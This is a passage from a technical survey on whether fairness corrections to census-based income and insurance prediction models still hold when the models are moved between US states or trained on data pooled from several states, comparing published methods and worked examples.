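A corrected model can fail its fairness test in a new state and still be fairer there than it would have been without the correction. In one experiment on census data, corrected models from California had smaller gaps in 11 other states than an uncorrected model, but the gaps were larger than the researchers had aimed for. In another, however, a correction that had helped in California widened the gap in six of seven other states, slightly in some and clearly in others.

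### What corrections do in the training state

Ding and colleagues first tested fairness corrections in the state where each model was trained. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 80% of each state's 2018 income records and tested them on the other 20%. They then applied learned fair representations, constrained training and threshold adjustment, each aimed at demographic parity between White and Black people.

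The effects differed widely between states. Threshold adjustment cost less than one percentage point of accuracy in some states and close to five in others. Learned fair representations narrowed the gap by about ten points in some states and hardly at all in others, including Hawaii. When the researchers aimed the corrections at equal opportunity instead, none of the three made a visible difference in Maine. (The learned representations used settings from a tutorial for the old Adult dataset, so poor tuning may explain some of their weak results.)

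The drop in overall accuracy probably varies partly because group sizes differ. Black people make up 1.01% of the records in Vermont, so a correction that changes only their predictions cannot lower overall accuracy by more than about one percentage point. In Mississippi, where their share is 29.92%, changing the predictions for 15% of Black workers would alter about 4.5% of all predictions. Overall accuracy can therefore fall only slightly even when a correction makes predictions much less accurate for the people whose predictions it changes.

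### Why a correction can fall short or overshoot

Ding and colleagues then tested threshold-adjusted models from particular states in the other 49. As with the uncorrected models, the gaps varied substantially and could change in either direction, so demographic parity in the training state did not guarantee it in another. They published these results as charts and did not list the gap for each state.

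Some of the variation must be due to chance, since a fifth of the 20 Black workers in Montana's sample is only four people. But thresholds can also fail for a reason unrelated to sample size, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model scores managers 0.8, technicians 0.4 and clerks 0.2, and these scores are the true chances of a high income in the source state. Group A has 60 managers, 20 technicians and 20 clerks. Group B has 20 managers, 40 technicians and 40 clerks. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the model predicts a high income for 60% of group A and 20% of group B. The developer lowers group B's threshold to 0.3, so that the model also predicts a high income for its technicians. Both groups now have a positive prediction rate of 60% and a true positive rate of 80%, which satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity.

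The table compares four possible target states. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap favours group B. Group A has the same jobs in all four.

| State | Group B's managers, technicians, clerks | Demographic parity gap, uncorrected | Corrected | Equal opportunity gap, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20, 40, 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Fewer technicians in group B | 20, 20, 60 | 40 | 20 | 36 | 13 |
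| More technicians in group B | 20, 60, 20 | 40 | −20 | 44 | −11 |
| Same jobs in both groups | 60, 20, 20 | 0 | −20 | 0 | −13 |
| Technicians' chance of a high income falls to 20% in both groups | 20, 40, 40 | 40 | 0 | 36 | 11 |

The lower threshold helps group B only through its technicians, so its effect on the group depends on how many technicians the group has. If there are fewer than in the training state, the correction is too small, and if there are more, it is too large, but either is better than no correction. Where the two groups have the same jobs, the lower threshold creates a gap that the uncorrected model would not have had.

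The last row shows the kind of conditional shift discussed earlier. Demographic parity still holds, but equal opportunity does not, even though technicians' pay fell equally in both groups.

Constrained training has the same weakness. It adjusts the model itself instead of the thresholds, but the size of the adjustment still depends on the source state's population.

### Why corrections lasted longer over time

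Fairness corrections carried over to later years much better than to new states. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap stayed almost constant, with or without a correction, so a model that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018. Gaps in equal opportunity were also nearly constant.

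The researchers left the reason open, but Chen and colleagues found that the recorded features barely changed between 2014 and 2018, which may explain the result. A fixed model's positive predictions depend only on those features, so demographic parity should be stable over that period. The features differ much more between states.

The two tests also differ in scale. The test over time used national data, which included a large number of Black workers each year, and changes in one region could offset changes in another. It does not show that a correction made in Montana or Vermont would last four years there.

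### From California to 11 other states

The Californian experiment in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* gives the clearest figures on how much of a fairness correction remains when a model is used in another state. The researchers trained logistic regression models on 80,000 Californians, and the models could not use race when making predictions. They used three other states to choose some of the settings for their own method, then tested all the methods in 11 further states, where White people made up 68% to 95% of the population.

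Each correction tried to keep the gap in the training data below one percentage point (a fairness tolerance of 0.01). The table shows averages over the 11 states and five training runs. The researchers trained separate models for demographic parity and equal opportunity, and the accuracy figures are for the demographic parity models.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
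|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.1% | 0.122 | 0.081 |
| Constrained training | 76.0% | 0.079 | 0.036 |
| Post-processing | 75.3% | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| Mixture of reweighted models | 76.4% | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Constrained training removed about a third of the uncorrected demographic parity gap, and post-processing removed about two-thirds. For equal opportunity, the order was reversed: constrained training removed more than half of the gap and post-processing less than a third. Neither method is clearly the safer choice for a move. (Post-processing here means adjusting the predictions of a finished model. It could not give each racial group its own threshold, as Ding and colleagues did, because race was not available.)

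The tolerance of 0.01 is a setting, not the models' measured gap in California, and a method can miss it in training or on new Californian records. The published results cover only the 11 other states, so the whole rise from 0.01 to 0.079 cannot be attributed to the move. The move probably caused much of it, since sampling error alone would be well under one percentage point with 80,000 records.

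On average across these states, the corrected models were also slightly more accurate than the uncorrected one. One possible reason is that the constrained and post-processed models predicted "yes" less often in the states with the largest White shares. If those states have fewer high earners than California, fewer positive predictions would tend to improve accuracy. In that case, the gain arose because the lower rate of "yes" predictions happened to suit lower-income states, and it would not appear in a richer state such as Maryland.

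The positive prediction rates also show that the states differed in more than racial composition. If each group's rate had been the same in every state, a gap of 0.04 between groups would have changed the overall rate by about one percentage point as the White share rose from 68% to 95%. For post-processing, the fitted line fell by about six points over that range. Because the models used only people's features, the features within racial groups must have differed between states.

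### A mixture of reweighted models

The paper's own method, called STABLE, prepares a model for many possible group sizes. It works in four steps:

1. Choose 30 different shares for the White group, ranging from very small to very large.
2. For each share, weight the Californian records to produce it, and train a logistic regression on them.
3. Add 20 models trained on records with some outcomes deliberately reversed, and two models that always give the same answer. These extra models make it easier to find a combination with a small gap.
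4. Find the weighted average of all these models that has the lowest estimated error while keeping the overall rate of positive predictions close to a target at every group share.

The target, t, is the uncorrected model's average prediction in the training data. Write r₁ and r₀ for the two groups' rates of positive predictions, π for the share of the first group, and P(π) for the overall rate. The method limits the average squared distance between P(π) and t, which splits into two parts:

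average of (P(π) − t)² = (r₁ − r₀)² · Var(π) + (average of P(π) − t)²

The first part grows with the demographic parity gap, and the second grows as the overall rate moves away from the target, so a limit on their sum controls both.

The paper calls the largest distance from the target a "deployment gap", which is different from a gap between groups. A model that predicts "yes" for 30% of each group has a demographic parity gap of zero, but if the target is 40%, its deployment gap is 0.10. In the worst of the 11 states, the deployment gap was 0.015 for the mixture, 0.055 for constrained training and 0.069 for post-processing. Staying close to the target matters to an organisation that can make only a certain number of positive decisions, but it does not make the decisions more equal.

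The mixture left a smaller gap between groups than post-processing for equal opportunity and a slightly larger one for demographic parity. Its results varied less between training runs. A variant that used the same collection of models with a different objective had similar gaps, 0.048 and 0.022, so the collection may account for much of the fairness gain. The mixture was also slower, taking about 248 seconds on a laptop for one demographic parity run, compared with 116 for constrained training and 8 for post-processing.

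The demographic parity version assumes that only the sizes of the groups change between states. If so, each method in the table would have the same gap between groups in all 11 states as it had in California. The researchers acknowledge that the real states did not follow this assumption exactly, which is probably also why the mixture's gap was 0.052 against a tolerance of 0.01.

### A guarantee that costs most of the accuracy

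Shifty, which Giguere and colleagues introduced in 2022, is more cautious. It sets aside some of the training data to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on the gap across a range of possible group sizes. If the limit is above the tolerance, Shifty returns no model. In the California experiment, this happened in one of 60 runs.

Shifty had by far the smallest gaps in the new states, but its accuracy was ten points lower than the uncorrected model's. It seems to have almost never predicted "yes". Its deployment gap for demographic parity was 0.403, which is about what such a model would have if the target were around 40%. For equal opportunity, where the target is a true positive rate, the deployment gap was 0.605. Shifty's accuracy of 64% to 65% is also roughly what always predicting "no" would achieve in states where a little over a third of workers are high earners.

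Shifty's models were therefore probably close to useless, with small gaps for the same reason as the Puerto Rican model of Ghodsi and colleagues. Shifty's guarantee covers only changes in group size, so the models' fairness in the 11 states is not evidence that the guarantee extends to real differences between states.

A looser tolerance might allow a more useful model, but Shifty's accuracy fell by as much as 30 points on the old Adult data and stayed close to 50% on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

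### Setting thresholds with local records

The methods so far use no data from the target state. Asiaee and Aryan propose a method for developers who have records from that state without outcomes, such as applications with unverified incomes. The records must include each person's group.

Their method begins by estimating each group's base rate in the target state. Under a group base-rate shift, a model's true and false positive rates stay the same, so a developer can rearrange the earlier formula for positive predictions:

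base rate = (positive prediction rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and it predicts "yes" for 38% of a group in the target state, the group's estimated base rate is (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 30%. Another method starts with a guess at the base rate, adjusts everyone's probabilities to match it, uses their average as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

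The developer then corrects each person's probability:

odds in the target state = odds in the source state × (group's base-rate odds in the target state / group's base-rate odds in the source state)

In the earlier example of people with a degree, the group's base rate fell from 50% to 20%, so its odds fell from 1 to 0.25. The odds for a person with a degree fell by the same factor, from 3 to 0.75, which lowered the probability from 75% to 43%.

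Finally, the developer picks a rate of positive predictions and finds, for each group, the threshold that produces that rate on the local records. To find the most accurate version that satisfies demographic parity, the developer tries several rates and estimates the error for each.

Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on artificial data and three existing datasets, again using shifts they created themselves rather than moves between states. On the artificial data, the adjustment reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, and accuracy fell by about two points. The adjustment also widened the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

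On the Adult data, the method reduced accuracy more when the groups' base rates were further apart. With base rates of 20% and 25%, it reduced the gap from 0.149 to 0.004 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. With base rates of 15% and 40%, it reduced the gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

On the artificial data, choosing thresholds from local records without correcting the probabilities gave a gap of 0.023, nearly as small as the full method's 0.020. Most of the improvement came from counting positive predictions in the target population. This is the most useful result for a move between states because such counting works under any kind of shift.

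The assumption about base rates fails in the earlier example where managers became less likely to earn a high income. The group's base rate fell from 44% to 32%, but the model's positive predictions did not change, so the method would still estimate 44%. Its thresholds would satisfy demographic parity, but its probabilities and accuracy estimate would be wrong, and no one could detect the mistake from the local records.

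Small groups limit the use of fairness corrections in practice. The two ways of estimating base rates performed about equally well in the experiments, and Asiaee and Aryan suggest that estimation is not the main difficulty when each group has at least 500 local records. The survey records for Montana, Vermont and Hawaii include far fewer Black workers than that.

### Public insurance in eight states

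In the public insurance experiment described earlier, Dentcheva and Tian also tested models trained on California data with fairness corrections. All the models were linear support vector machines, so differences in the results came from the corrections.

Three standard corrections had almost no effect on the gap in true positive rates between men and women, which was already small. The average ratio of the lower rate to the higher was 0.951 without a correction and between 0.950 and 0.951 with one.

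The researchers tested two of these methods on the five racial groups. One limits the statistical association between group membership and the model's score, and it again had little effect. The other constrains training to aim for equal opportunity. The table compares this second method with the uncorrected model and with a risk-averse method that Dentcheva and Tian developed. As in the earlier table, each figure is the average ratio of the lowest group's true positive rate to the highest group's.

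| Tested in | No correction | Constrained training | Risk-averse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.831 |
| Arizona | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.808 |
| Florida | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.790 |
| Illinois | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.810 |
| Georgia | 0.765 | 0.746 | 0.845 |
| New York | 0.789 | 0.766 | 0.835 |
| Texas | 0.748 | 0.720 | 0.822 |
| Massachusetts | 0.758 | 0.688 | 0.811 |

Constrained training improved the ratio in California and Arizona but lowered it in the other six states, though only trivially in Florida and slightly in Illinois. The largest drop was in Massachusetts, where a statistical test rejected equal true positive rates in six of 100 runs without constrained training and in 35 with it. In California, constrained training reduced rejections from 21 to six.

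Dentcheva and Tian think the correction fitted California too closely. It worked on Californians who were not in the training data, so the problem was not just that the model had memorised particular people. The adjustment suited California's population but not most other states'. The same kind of failure occurs in the invented example, where the lower threshold creates a gap that was not there before.

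When sex and race were combined into ten groups, constrained training lowered the ratio even in California, from 0.595 to 0.587. Some of those groups have very few people with public insurance, so noise in the training data may also have distorted the correction.

The risk-averse method had the best ratio in all eight states. It calculates a separate risk for each combination of outcome and group, where the risk is the average error plus a penalty for unusually large errors. It then combines these risks with further penalties when they differ. For one outcome and two groups with risks ρ₁ and ρ₂ and shares w₁ and w₂, the combined risk is:

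w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + κ · w₁w₂ · |ρ₁ − ρ₂|

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. A similar formula then combines the risks for people with and without insurance.

There is reason to be cautious about what this method achieved, because the penalty for differences between groups had almost no effect on the insurance task when Dentcheva and Tian varied it. The improvement came from the penalty for differences between insured and uninsured people. That penalty may have led the model to recognise more insured people in every group, which improves the ratio between the groups' true positive rates even if the difference stays the same. For example, true positive rates of 30% and 40% have a ratio of 0.75, while 60% and 70% have a ratio of 0.86.

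The method's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was also worse in some states. It was the highest of all the methods in California, New York, Massachusetts, Arizona and Illinois, but the lowest in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where it was 2.4 to 3.6 points below the uncorrected model's. Public coverage is less common in those three states. Unlike the other five, they had not extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to most poor adults. A person with the same recorded features could therefore qualify in California but not in Texas, a conditional shift created by law.

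### Foundation models moved between three states

Newer models still have the problem. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many other tables. It receives labelled records from a new task as context and predicts the outcome for another person by weighting some of those records more than others. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) tested such models on the income task, moving them from Arizona to Massachusetts, Massachusetts to Michigan, and Michigan to Arizona.

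The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Combining a personal attribute that has two values with the two possible outcomes gives four groups, such as high earners with the attribute and high earners without it.

The foundation model TabPFN-3 had an average worst-group accuracy of 64.2% across the three moves, no better than the 64.3% for XGBoost, a smaller model.

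Kim and colleagues then adapted TabPFN-3 by retraining about 0.016% of its parameters, which control how much weight each context record receives. They tried two versions, neither of which uses the true groups. One instead groups the training records by similarity and concentrates on the group with the largest error. The other divides the records into several subsets, treats each as a separate source of evidence about the outcome, and trains for unfavourable mixtures of them.

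| Worst-group accuracy | Arizona to Massachusetts | Massachusetts to Michigan | Michigan to Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 61.6% | 71.9% | 59.1% |
| Adapted to the worst group | 69.7% | 66.4% | 68.8% |
| Adapted to mixed sources | 73.8% | 70.5% | 71.4% |

Both versions of the adaptation helped substantially in two of the moves and did harm in the third. The harm was already present before the move, when the adaptation reduced worst-group accuracy within Massachusetts from 77.0% to 70.9% in one version and 72.8% in the other. The original model did much better at home in Massachusetts than in Arizona or Michigan, so the adaptation had less to fix.

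These results do not show whether the gaps between groups became smaller. If a model's true positive rate rose from 60% to 70% for one group and from 75% to 90% for another, its worst-group accuracy could improve by ten points while the equal opportunity gap grew from 15 points to 20. Kim and colleagues' method is meant to protect the group with the lowest accuracy, which is a reasonable goal but different from equality.

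### What each method assumes

The table compares the assumptions behind the methods and the effect of a conditional shift on each.

| Method | Data needed from the target state | What should stay the same | Effect of a conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard correction for demographic parity | None | The features within each group | The gap stays closed if the features do not change, but accuracy can fall |
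| Standard correction for equal opportunity | None | The features of high earners within each group | The gap can reopen |
| Mixture of reweighted models, demographic parity version | None | The features and outcomes within each group | The gap stays closed if the features do not change, but accuracy can fall |
| Shifty | None | The features and outcomes within each group | The guarantee no longer applies |
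| Target-aware thresholds | Features and group membership | The features of people with a given outcome and group | Demographic parity still holds, but the estimated base rates and accuracy can be wrong |
| Risk-averse training | None | The errors should resemble those in a moderately reweighted source population | A large change is outside what the method prepares for |
| Adapted foundation models | None | The features within each combination of group and outcome | The mixed-source version can prepare for patterns found in parts of the source data, but not for new ones |

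The equal opportunity version of the mixture makes a weaker assumption than the one in the table. It requires only that people with a given outcome and group have the same features in both states, and that the overall share of high earners does not change. The adapted foundation models also allow both the sizes of racial groups and their base rates to change, because their groups are defined by outcome as well as race.

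Most of these methods adjust for the target state by reweighting records from the source state. As with the employment model discussed earlier, that helps little when the same kind of person has different outcomes in the target state. Reweighting California's nurses by age, race or hours doesn't show what nurses earn in Mississippi. A method could give more weight to the lower-paid nurses, but without incomes from Mississippi, how much more would be a guess.

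Demographic parity is the exception, because a developer can restore it in the target state by counting predictions and adjusting the thresholds, even if every assumption about incomes is wrong. The new thresholds may give positive predictions to the wrong people. In the invented example, technicians in group B still receive a "yes" even though their chance of a high income has halved, and the model still passes the demographic parity test.

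## Training on one state, several states or the whole country

Developers can learn what nurses earn in Mississippi from that state's records, but not from California's. A developer with income data from several states can pool it to train one national model, train a separate model for each state, or add records from a few other states to a small local sample.

### National and state models in their own territory

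Ding and colleagues compared a national model with separate state models on the income task. They trained the national model on records from the whole country and corrected it once for demographic parity. They trained and corrected each state model on records from its own state, tested it on other people from that state, and combined the results. The gaps below are the rate of positive predictions for White people minus the rate for Black people, in percentage points.

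| | National accuracy | State accuracy | National gap | State gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 82.8% | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 79.4% | 16.6 | 14.0 |
| Threshold adjustment | 79.2% | 80.2% | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The state models were more accurate in every row, by 0.7 to 1.1 points. A likely reason is that the ten features leave out the state, so a national model cannot learn that the same job pays more in Maryland than in Arkansas. A model trained only on Maryland data learns Maryland's pay without that feature.

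Model size may also have helped the separate state models. Each model had only five small decision trees, so the national model had five trees for the whole country, while the state models had five for each state. A larger national model that also used the state as a feature might match the state models, but the comparison did not include one.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ghodsi and colleagues, whose national model had smaller racial gaps than typical state models. But Ding and colleagues tested each state model in its own state, while Ghodsi and colleagues tested each one in the other 50 places. An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that 70% of people in a certain job are high earners in state 1, 55% in state 2 and 30% in state 3, and that each state has the same number of people in that job.

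| Model | Prediction | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each state's own model, used at home | Yes, yes, no | 65% |
| One national model (overall chance 52%) | Yes everywhere | 52% |
| Each state's model, used in the other two | Depends on the source state | 43% |

The example is about accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to gaps between groups. A correction fitted to one state can work better there than a national correction, but worse in other states.

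The two studies also measured different gaps, demographic parity in one and equalized odds in the other. Neither reports how a state's own model and a national model compare on error rates by race within each state. On the available evidence, a developer with plenty of local records has reason to prefer a local model, and a developer with no local records has reason to prefer a national model to a model trained on another state's data.

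Some methods combine the two approaches. *On the Power of Source Screening for Learning Shared Feature Extractors* (2026) treats each state as a separate source for the income task. Its method learns one way of combining the features for all states, but fits a separate logistic regression for each.

### What a national average can hide

A national model can satisfy demographic parity across the country while having large gaps between groups in individual states. Suppose two states, East and West, each have 1,000 workers in group A and 1,000 in group B.

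| | Positive predictions, group A | Positive predictions, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| West | 30% | 50% | −20 points |
| Both states together | 45% | 45% | 0 |

A model that predicts "yes" for managers would produce this result if group A had more managers than group B in East and fewer in West. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the model treats the groups equally, but it doesn't in either state.

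Researchers have studied this problem in federated learning, where several data holders, called clients, train a model together without pooling their records. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) proves that a model can be fair over all clients combined but unfair at individual clients, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel. This happens in the example, with each state as a client.

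The national result is also fragile because it depends on the sizes of the states. If East had twice as many workers in each group, the model would predict "yes" for 50% of group A and 43% of group B, even though no individual worker's prediction would change. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) includes a related theorem that if a model is perfectly fair overall whatever the clients' sizes, it must be fair at each client.

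A model can achieve parity in every state without achieving it nationally. Suppose a country has two states, East and West, and a model predicts "yes" for 50% of each group in East and 30% of each group in West. If 80% of group A live in East and 80% of group B live in West, 46% of group A and 34% of group B receive a "yes" nationally.

The national gap therefore has two parts. Write w for the share of a group that lives in state s, and r for the group's rate of positive predictions there:

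national gap = Σ w(s, A) · [r(s, A) − r(s, B)] + Σ [w(s, A) − w(s, B)] · r(s, B)

The first sum averages the gaps within states. The second comes from differences in where the two groups live, so it is zero if both groups are spread across the states in the same way. In the last example, the first sum is zero and the second is 12 points.

A developer can require both local and global parity. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) sets them as separate constraints in one optimisation problem, with a predictor that can use each person's group and client. But exact parity at both levels can substantially reduce accuracy. If two states have different racial mixes, it requires the same rate of positive predictions in both. In Maryland 51% of workers are high earners, and in Mississippi 28% are. A common rate of 40% would mean wrongly labelling at least 12 of every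 100 workers in Mississippi as high earners and missing at least 11 high earners among every 100 workers in Maryland.

### Adding Californians to a small South Dakota sample

A small state may not have enough records to train a good model, so a developer may want to add records from other states. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested this on the income task. They trained models on 4,000 records from South Dakota, with and without 12,000 more from California, and tested both sets of models on South Dakotans. The table gives the changes from adding the California records, in percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy for the racial group on which the model does worst.

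| Model | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Gradient boosting | −2.6 | −2.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | −3.5 | −2.3 |
| Neural network | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| XGBoost | No significant drop | No significant drop |

Training on four times as much data made four of the five models worse, but the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served racial groups did not change significantly.

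The results by race are uncertain because South Dakota has few workers in some racial groups. Its 2019 file has 4,949 usable records, about 51 of them from Black workers. If Shen and colleagues used a similar file and took 4,000 records for training, fewer than a thousand remained for testing, and about ten of those would be from Black workers.

A conditional shift would cause such a drop in accuracy. Suppose 30% of technicians are high earners in South Dakota and 60% in California. A model trained only on South Dakotans predicts "no" for technicians and is right for 70% of them in that state. In the combined data, three-quarters of the records are Californian, so about 52% of technicians are high earners if the job is equally common in both states. A model trained on the combined data therefore predicts "yes", which is right for only 30% of South Dakota's technicians.

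XGBoost may have done better because it can learn different rules for different kinds of people. Place of birth, one of the ten features, could partly indicate that a record comes from South Dakota. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues increased the training data from 4,000 to 16,000 records while keeping it one-quarter South Dakotan and three-quarters Californian. Accuracy in South Dakota rose for every model, by 1.8 points for XGBoost and 1.5 for nearest neighbours. Because adding data without changing its composition improved accuracy, the earlier drop came from the shift towards California.

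They also tested the models on a mixture of people from all the data sources. On this mixture, adding the Californian records raised logistic regression's accuracy from 76.8% to 78.4% and gradient boosting's from 78.9% to 80.2%. A developer who looked only at the combined score would miss the decline in South Dakota.

Other states were better sources of training data for South Dakota than California was. Records from Louisiana helped as much as a mixture from states near South Dakota, such as Nebraska and Iowa, so a state's distance from South Dakota does not reliably indicate how useful its records will be. South Dakota's own records from later years helped most, though only slightly more than Louisiana's.

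Choosing data sources to improve overall performance does not necessarily reduce racial gaps. In the main part of their study, Shen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care. At two target hospitals, adding data from the three most similar hospitals gave better overall predictions than adding data from the three least similar. But the accuracy gap between racial groups fell from 32.9 to 5.0 points at one target hospital and rose from 19.8 to 44.8 at the other. Small samples probably explain much of this variation.

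### Choosing and weighting other states

A developer can give a state's records less weight instead of leaving them out. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025) trained XGBoost on Californian records, gradually added Puerto Rican ones, and tested the model in each of the other 49 states. The model predicted the logarithm of income, so they measured its average squared error.

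When all records had equal weight, adding Puerto Rican records first reduced the error in Texas and then increased it. In Washington, the error rose from the start. The other target states followed one of these two patterns. Weighting each person by how typical their features were of the target state did not prevent the increase in error, because such weights cannot correct for a conditional shift, meaning a difference between places in how the outcome depends on the features.

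Jeong and Rothenhäusler's own method gives one weight to all Californian records and another to all Puerto Rican ones. It chooses the two weights so that the weighted mix of about 500 occupations comes as close as possible to the mix in the target state:

minimise Σ (target share − w₁ · California share − w₂ · Puerto Rico share)², summed over occupations, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

For Washington, the weight on Puerto Rico was close to zero, which prevented most of the harm. For Texas, error fell when Puerto Rican records were included and stayed low even when they outnumbered Californian records.

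In *Data quality or data quantity?*, Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025) studied how to choose which state's data to collect. In their example, a developer has records from only 30 Californians and can add 1,000 from one of ten other states. Their data usefulness coefficient, between 0 and 1, predicts what share of the avoidable error the new records would remove. If the other state's population were identical to California's, the coefficient would be 1,000/1,030, or about 0.97, and any difference between the states lowers it.

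The developer can estimate the coefficient without knowing anyone's income in the other states:

1. For each feature, subtract the average among the 30 Californians from the known average for all of California.
2. Subtract the same sample average from the average in the other state.
3. Calculate the squared correlation between the two lists of differences.

The coefficient is high when the other state's records would move the sample's averages towards California's true averages. It was higher for New York and New Jersey than for Pennsylvania and Ohio, and records from New York and New Jersey did lead to better predictions of Californian incomes. This fits the share of workers who are high earners, which is 44% in California and New York and 51% in New Jersey, but only 38% in Pennsylvania and 36% in Ohio.

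Zhang and Rothenhäusler also show why records from another state have a limited value, however many there are. In a simple version of their model, the number of local records that n records from the other state can replace is:

1 / (d + 1/n)

Here d measures the difference between the states. If d is 0.01, then 1,000 outside records are worth about 91 local ones, 10,000 are worth about 99, and no number of outside records is worth more than 100 local ones. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a small number of Puerto Rican records improved models trained on Californian data.

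The same researchers also studied how to predict incomes across the country using a fixed total number of records from California, Pennsylvania, New York, Florida and Texas. Models trained on equal numbers of records from each state generally predicted better than models trained on one state, and models trained on proportions chosen by the researchers' method did much better still.

These methods depend on Zhang and Rothenhäusler's assumption that differences between states come from many small random changes, so that states whose residents have similar features also tend to have similar pay for people with the same features. A single large difference, such as a state's rules for Medicaid, can break that link. Both studies measured only the error in predicted income, so training on a state that their methods rank highly could still widen a racial gap.

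### More records and irreducible error

The table gives the full results of Ding and colleagues' comparison between 1994 and 2018. The 2018 data have about 32 times as many records, so the comparison helps show whether a large enough national dataset would close the gaps between groups.

| | 1994 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
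| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The newer model recognised more high earners in both groups, but the improvement was larger for White people. A bigger dataset therefore does not guarantee a smaller gap. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because the two datasets come from different surveys with different features, and $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994 than in 2018. Training on 2018 samples of increasing size would be a cleaner test. In South Dakota, adding more local records reduced XGBoost's accuracy gap between racial groups from 17.0 to 13.6 points, though most other models showed little change.

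More records can help only with the part of the error that comes from having too little data. If 30 of every 100 people with the same ten answers are high earners, the best prediction for all of them is "no", and it will be wrong for 30. A billion more records would only establish the 30% more precisely. The error that remains for the best possible model is the irreducible error, also called the Bayes error. If r(x) is the true chance of a high income for people with features x, it equals:

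E[min(r(X), 1 − r(X))]

Better data can greatly reduce errors in facial recognition, where the irreducible error is close to zero. IBM reported a tenfold drop in errors for darker-skinned women after retraining its system on more diverse images. For the census tasks, Ding and colleagues suspect that well-tuned tree ensembles are already near the irreducible error. If so, no other correction for demographic parity or equal error rates could outperform adjusting such a model's thresholds.

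Irreducible error depends on which features a model uses. Suppose that 65% of people with a certain set of answers are high earners in Maryland and 40% in West Virginia, with equal numbers of these people in each state. A model that does not include state as a feature predicts "yes" for all of them and is wrong for 47.5%. A model that includes it predicts "yes" in Maryland and "no" in West Virginia, which lowers the error to 37.5%. Training a separate model for each state gives the same improvement, but it means treating people with identical answers differently.

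### Two applicants on either side of a state line

Two people with those answers might apply for a loan from a lender that uses predicted income. They have the same occupation, education, age, race and working hours, but one lives in Cumberland, Maryland, and the other lives just across the Potomac River in Ridgeley, West Virginia. The national model predicts "yes" for both, while separate state models predict "yes" only for the applicant in Cumberland.

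The argument for treating them differently is that the model is predicting a fact, their income, and the state they live in is evidence about it. The national model would be wrong for 60% of such people in West Virginia, and the state model for 40%. Overestimating someone's income can also harm them, since it can lead to a loan they cannot repay. An agency estimating how many households fall below an income limit would have an even stronger reason to use local data, because a national model would misclassify many low earners in poorer states.

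The argument against giving the two applicants different answers is that neither has done anything to deserve one. If the lender treats predicted income as a sign of a person's ability or prospects, it penalises the applicant in Ridgeley for other people's low wages. Someone in a cheaper place may also be able to repay the same loan from a smaller income.

The state is also crude evidence about these two people, who live in the same local economy and could even work for the same employer. The Maryland model reflects pay around Baltimore and Washington, far from Cumberland. The survey records smaller areas, each with at least 100,000 people, which would often be a better guide to local pay. But in segregated cities, these areas may indicate a person's race more accurately than the state does.

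Even a worker's state carries some information about race. Black people make up 22.40% of the workers in Maryland's records and 3.23% in West Virginia's, so a rule that favours Marylanders gives Black workers as a whole more positive predictions. A rule that lowers predictions in Mississippi gives them fewer. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, using state models slightly narrowed the national gap overall.

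The accuracy argument is convincing for estimating incomes but much weaker when predictions are used to decide who receives an opportunity, because a person's chance then depends on an average that may not describe their own town. The principle that similar people should be treated similarly does not resolve the disagreement, since someone still has to decide whether living in different states makes two people relevantly different.

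If a fairness correction sets a separate threshold for each racial group in each state, two Black applicants with identical answers and scores can receive different decisions in different states. The threshold for Black workers would depend on thousands of records in Maryland, but on only about 16 in Montana after a fifth of the records had been set aside for testing.

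## Judging a model before it is used in a new state

How well a developer can judge a model before using it in a new state depends on the records available from that state. With no local records, the developer can only calculate how large a gap between groups could become if the new state differed from the old one by an assumed amount. Records without outcomes are enough to measure demographic parity, but the other fairness measures require assumptions about pay. Records with outcomes allow a direct test, though many states have too few people in the smaller groups for a precise result.

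### Worst-case bounds without local records

Chen and colleagues derived upper limits on fairness gaps after a shift of limited size. Their theorem for demographic parity rests on a short calculation. Take one group, and write ω(x) for how common people with features x are among its members in the target state, divided by how common they are in the source state. If managers make up 20% of the group in the source state and 30% in the target state, ω is 1.5 for managers. The group's rate of positive predictions then changes by the covariance between ω and the predictions, calculated on the source state's members:

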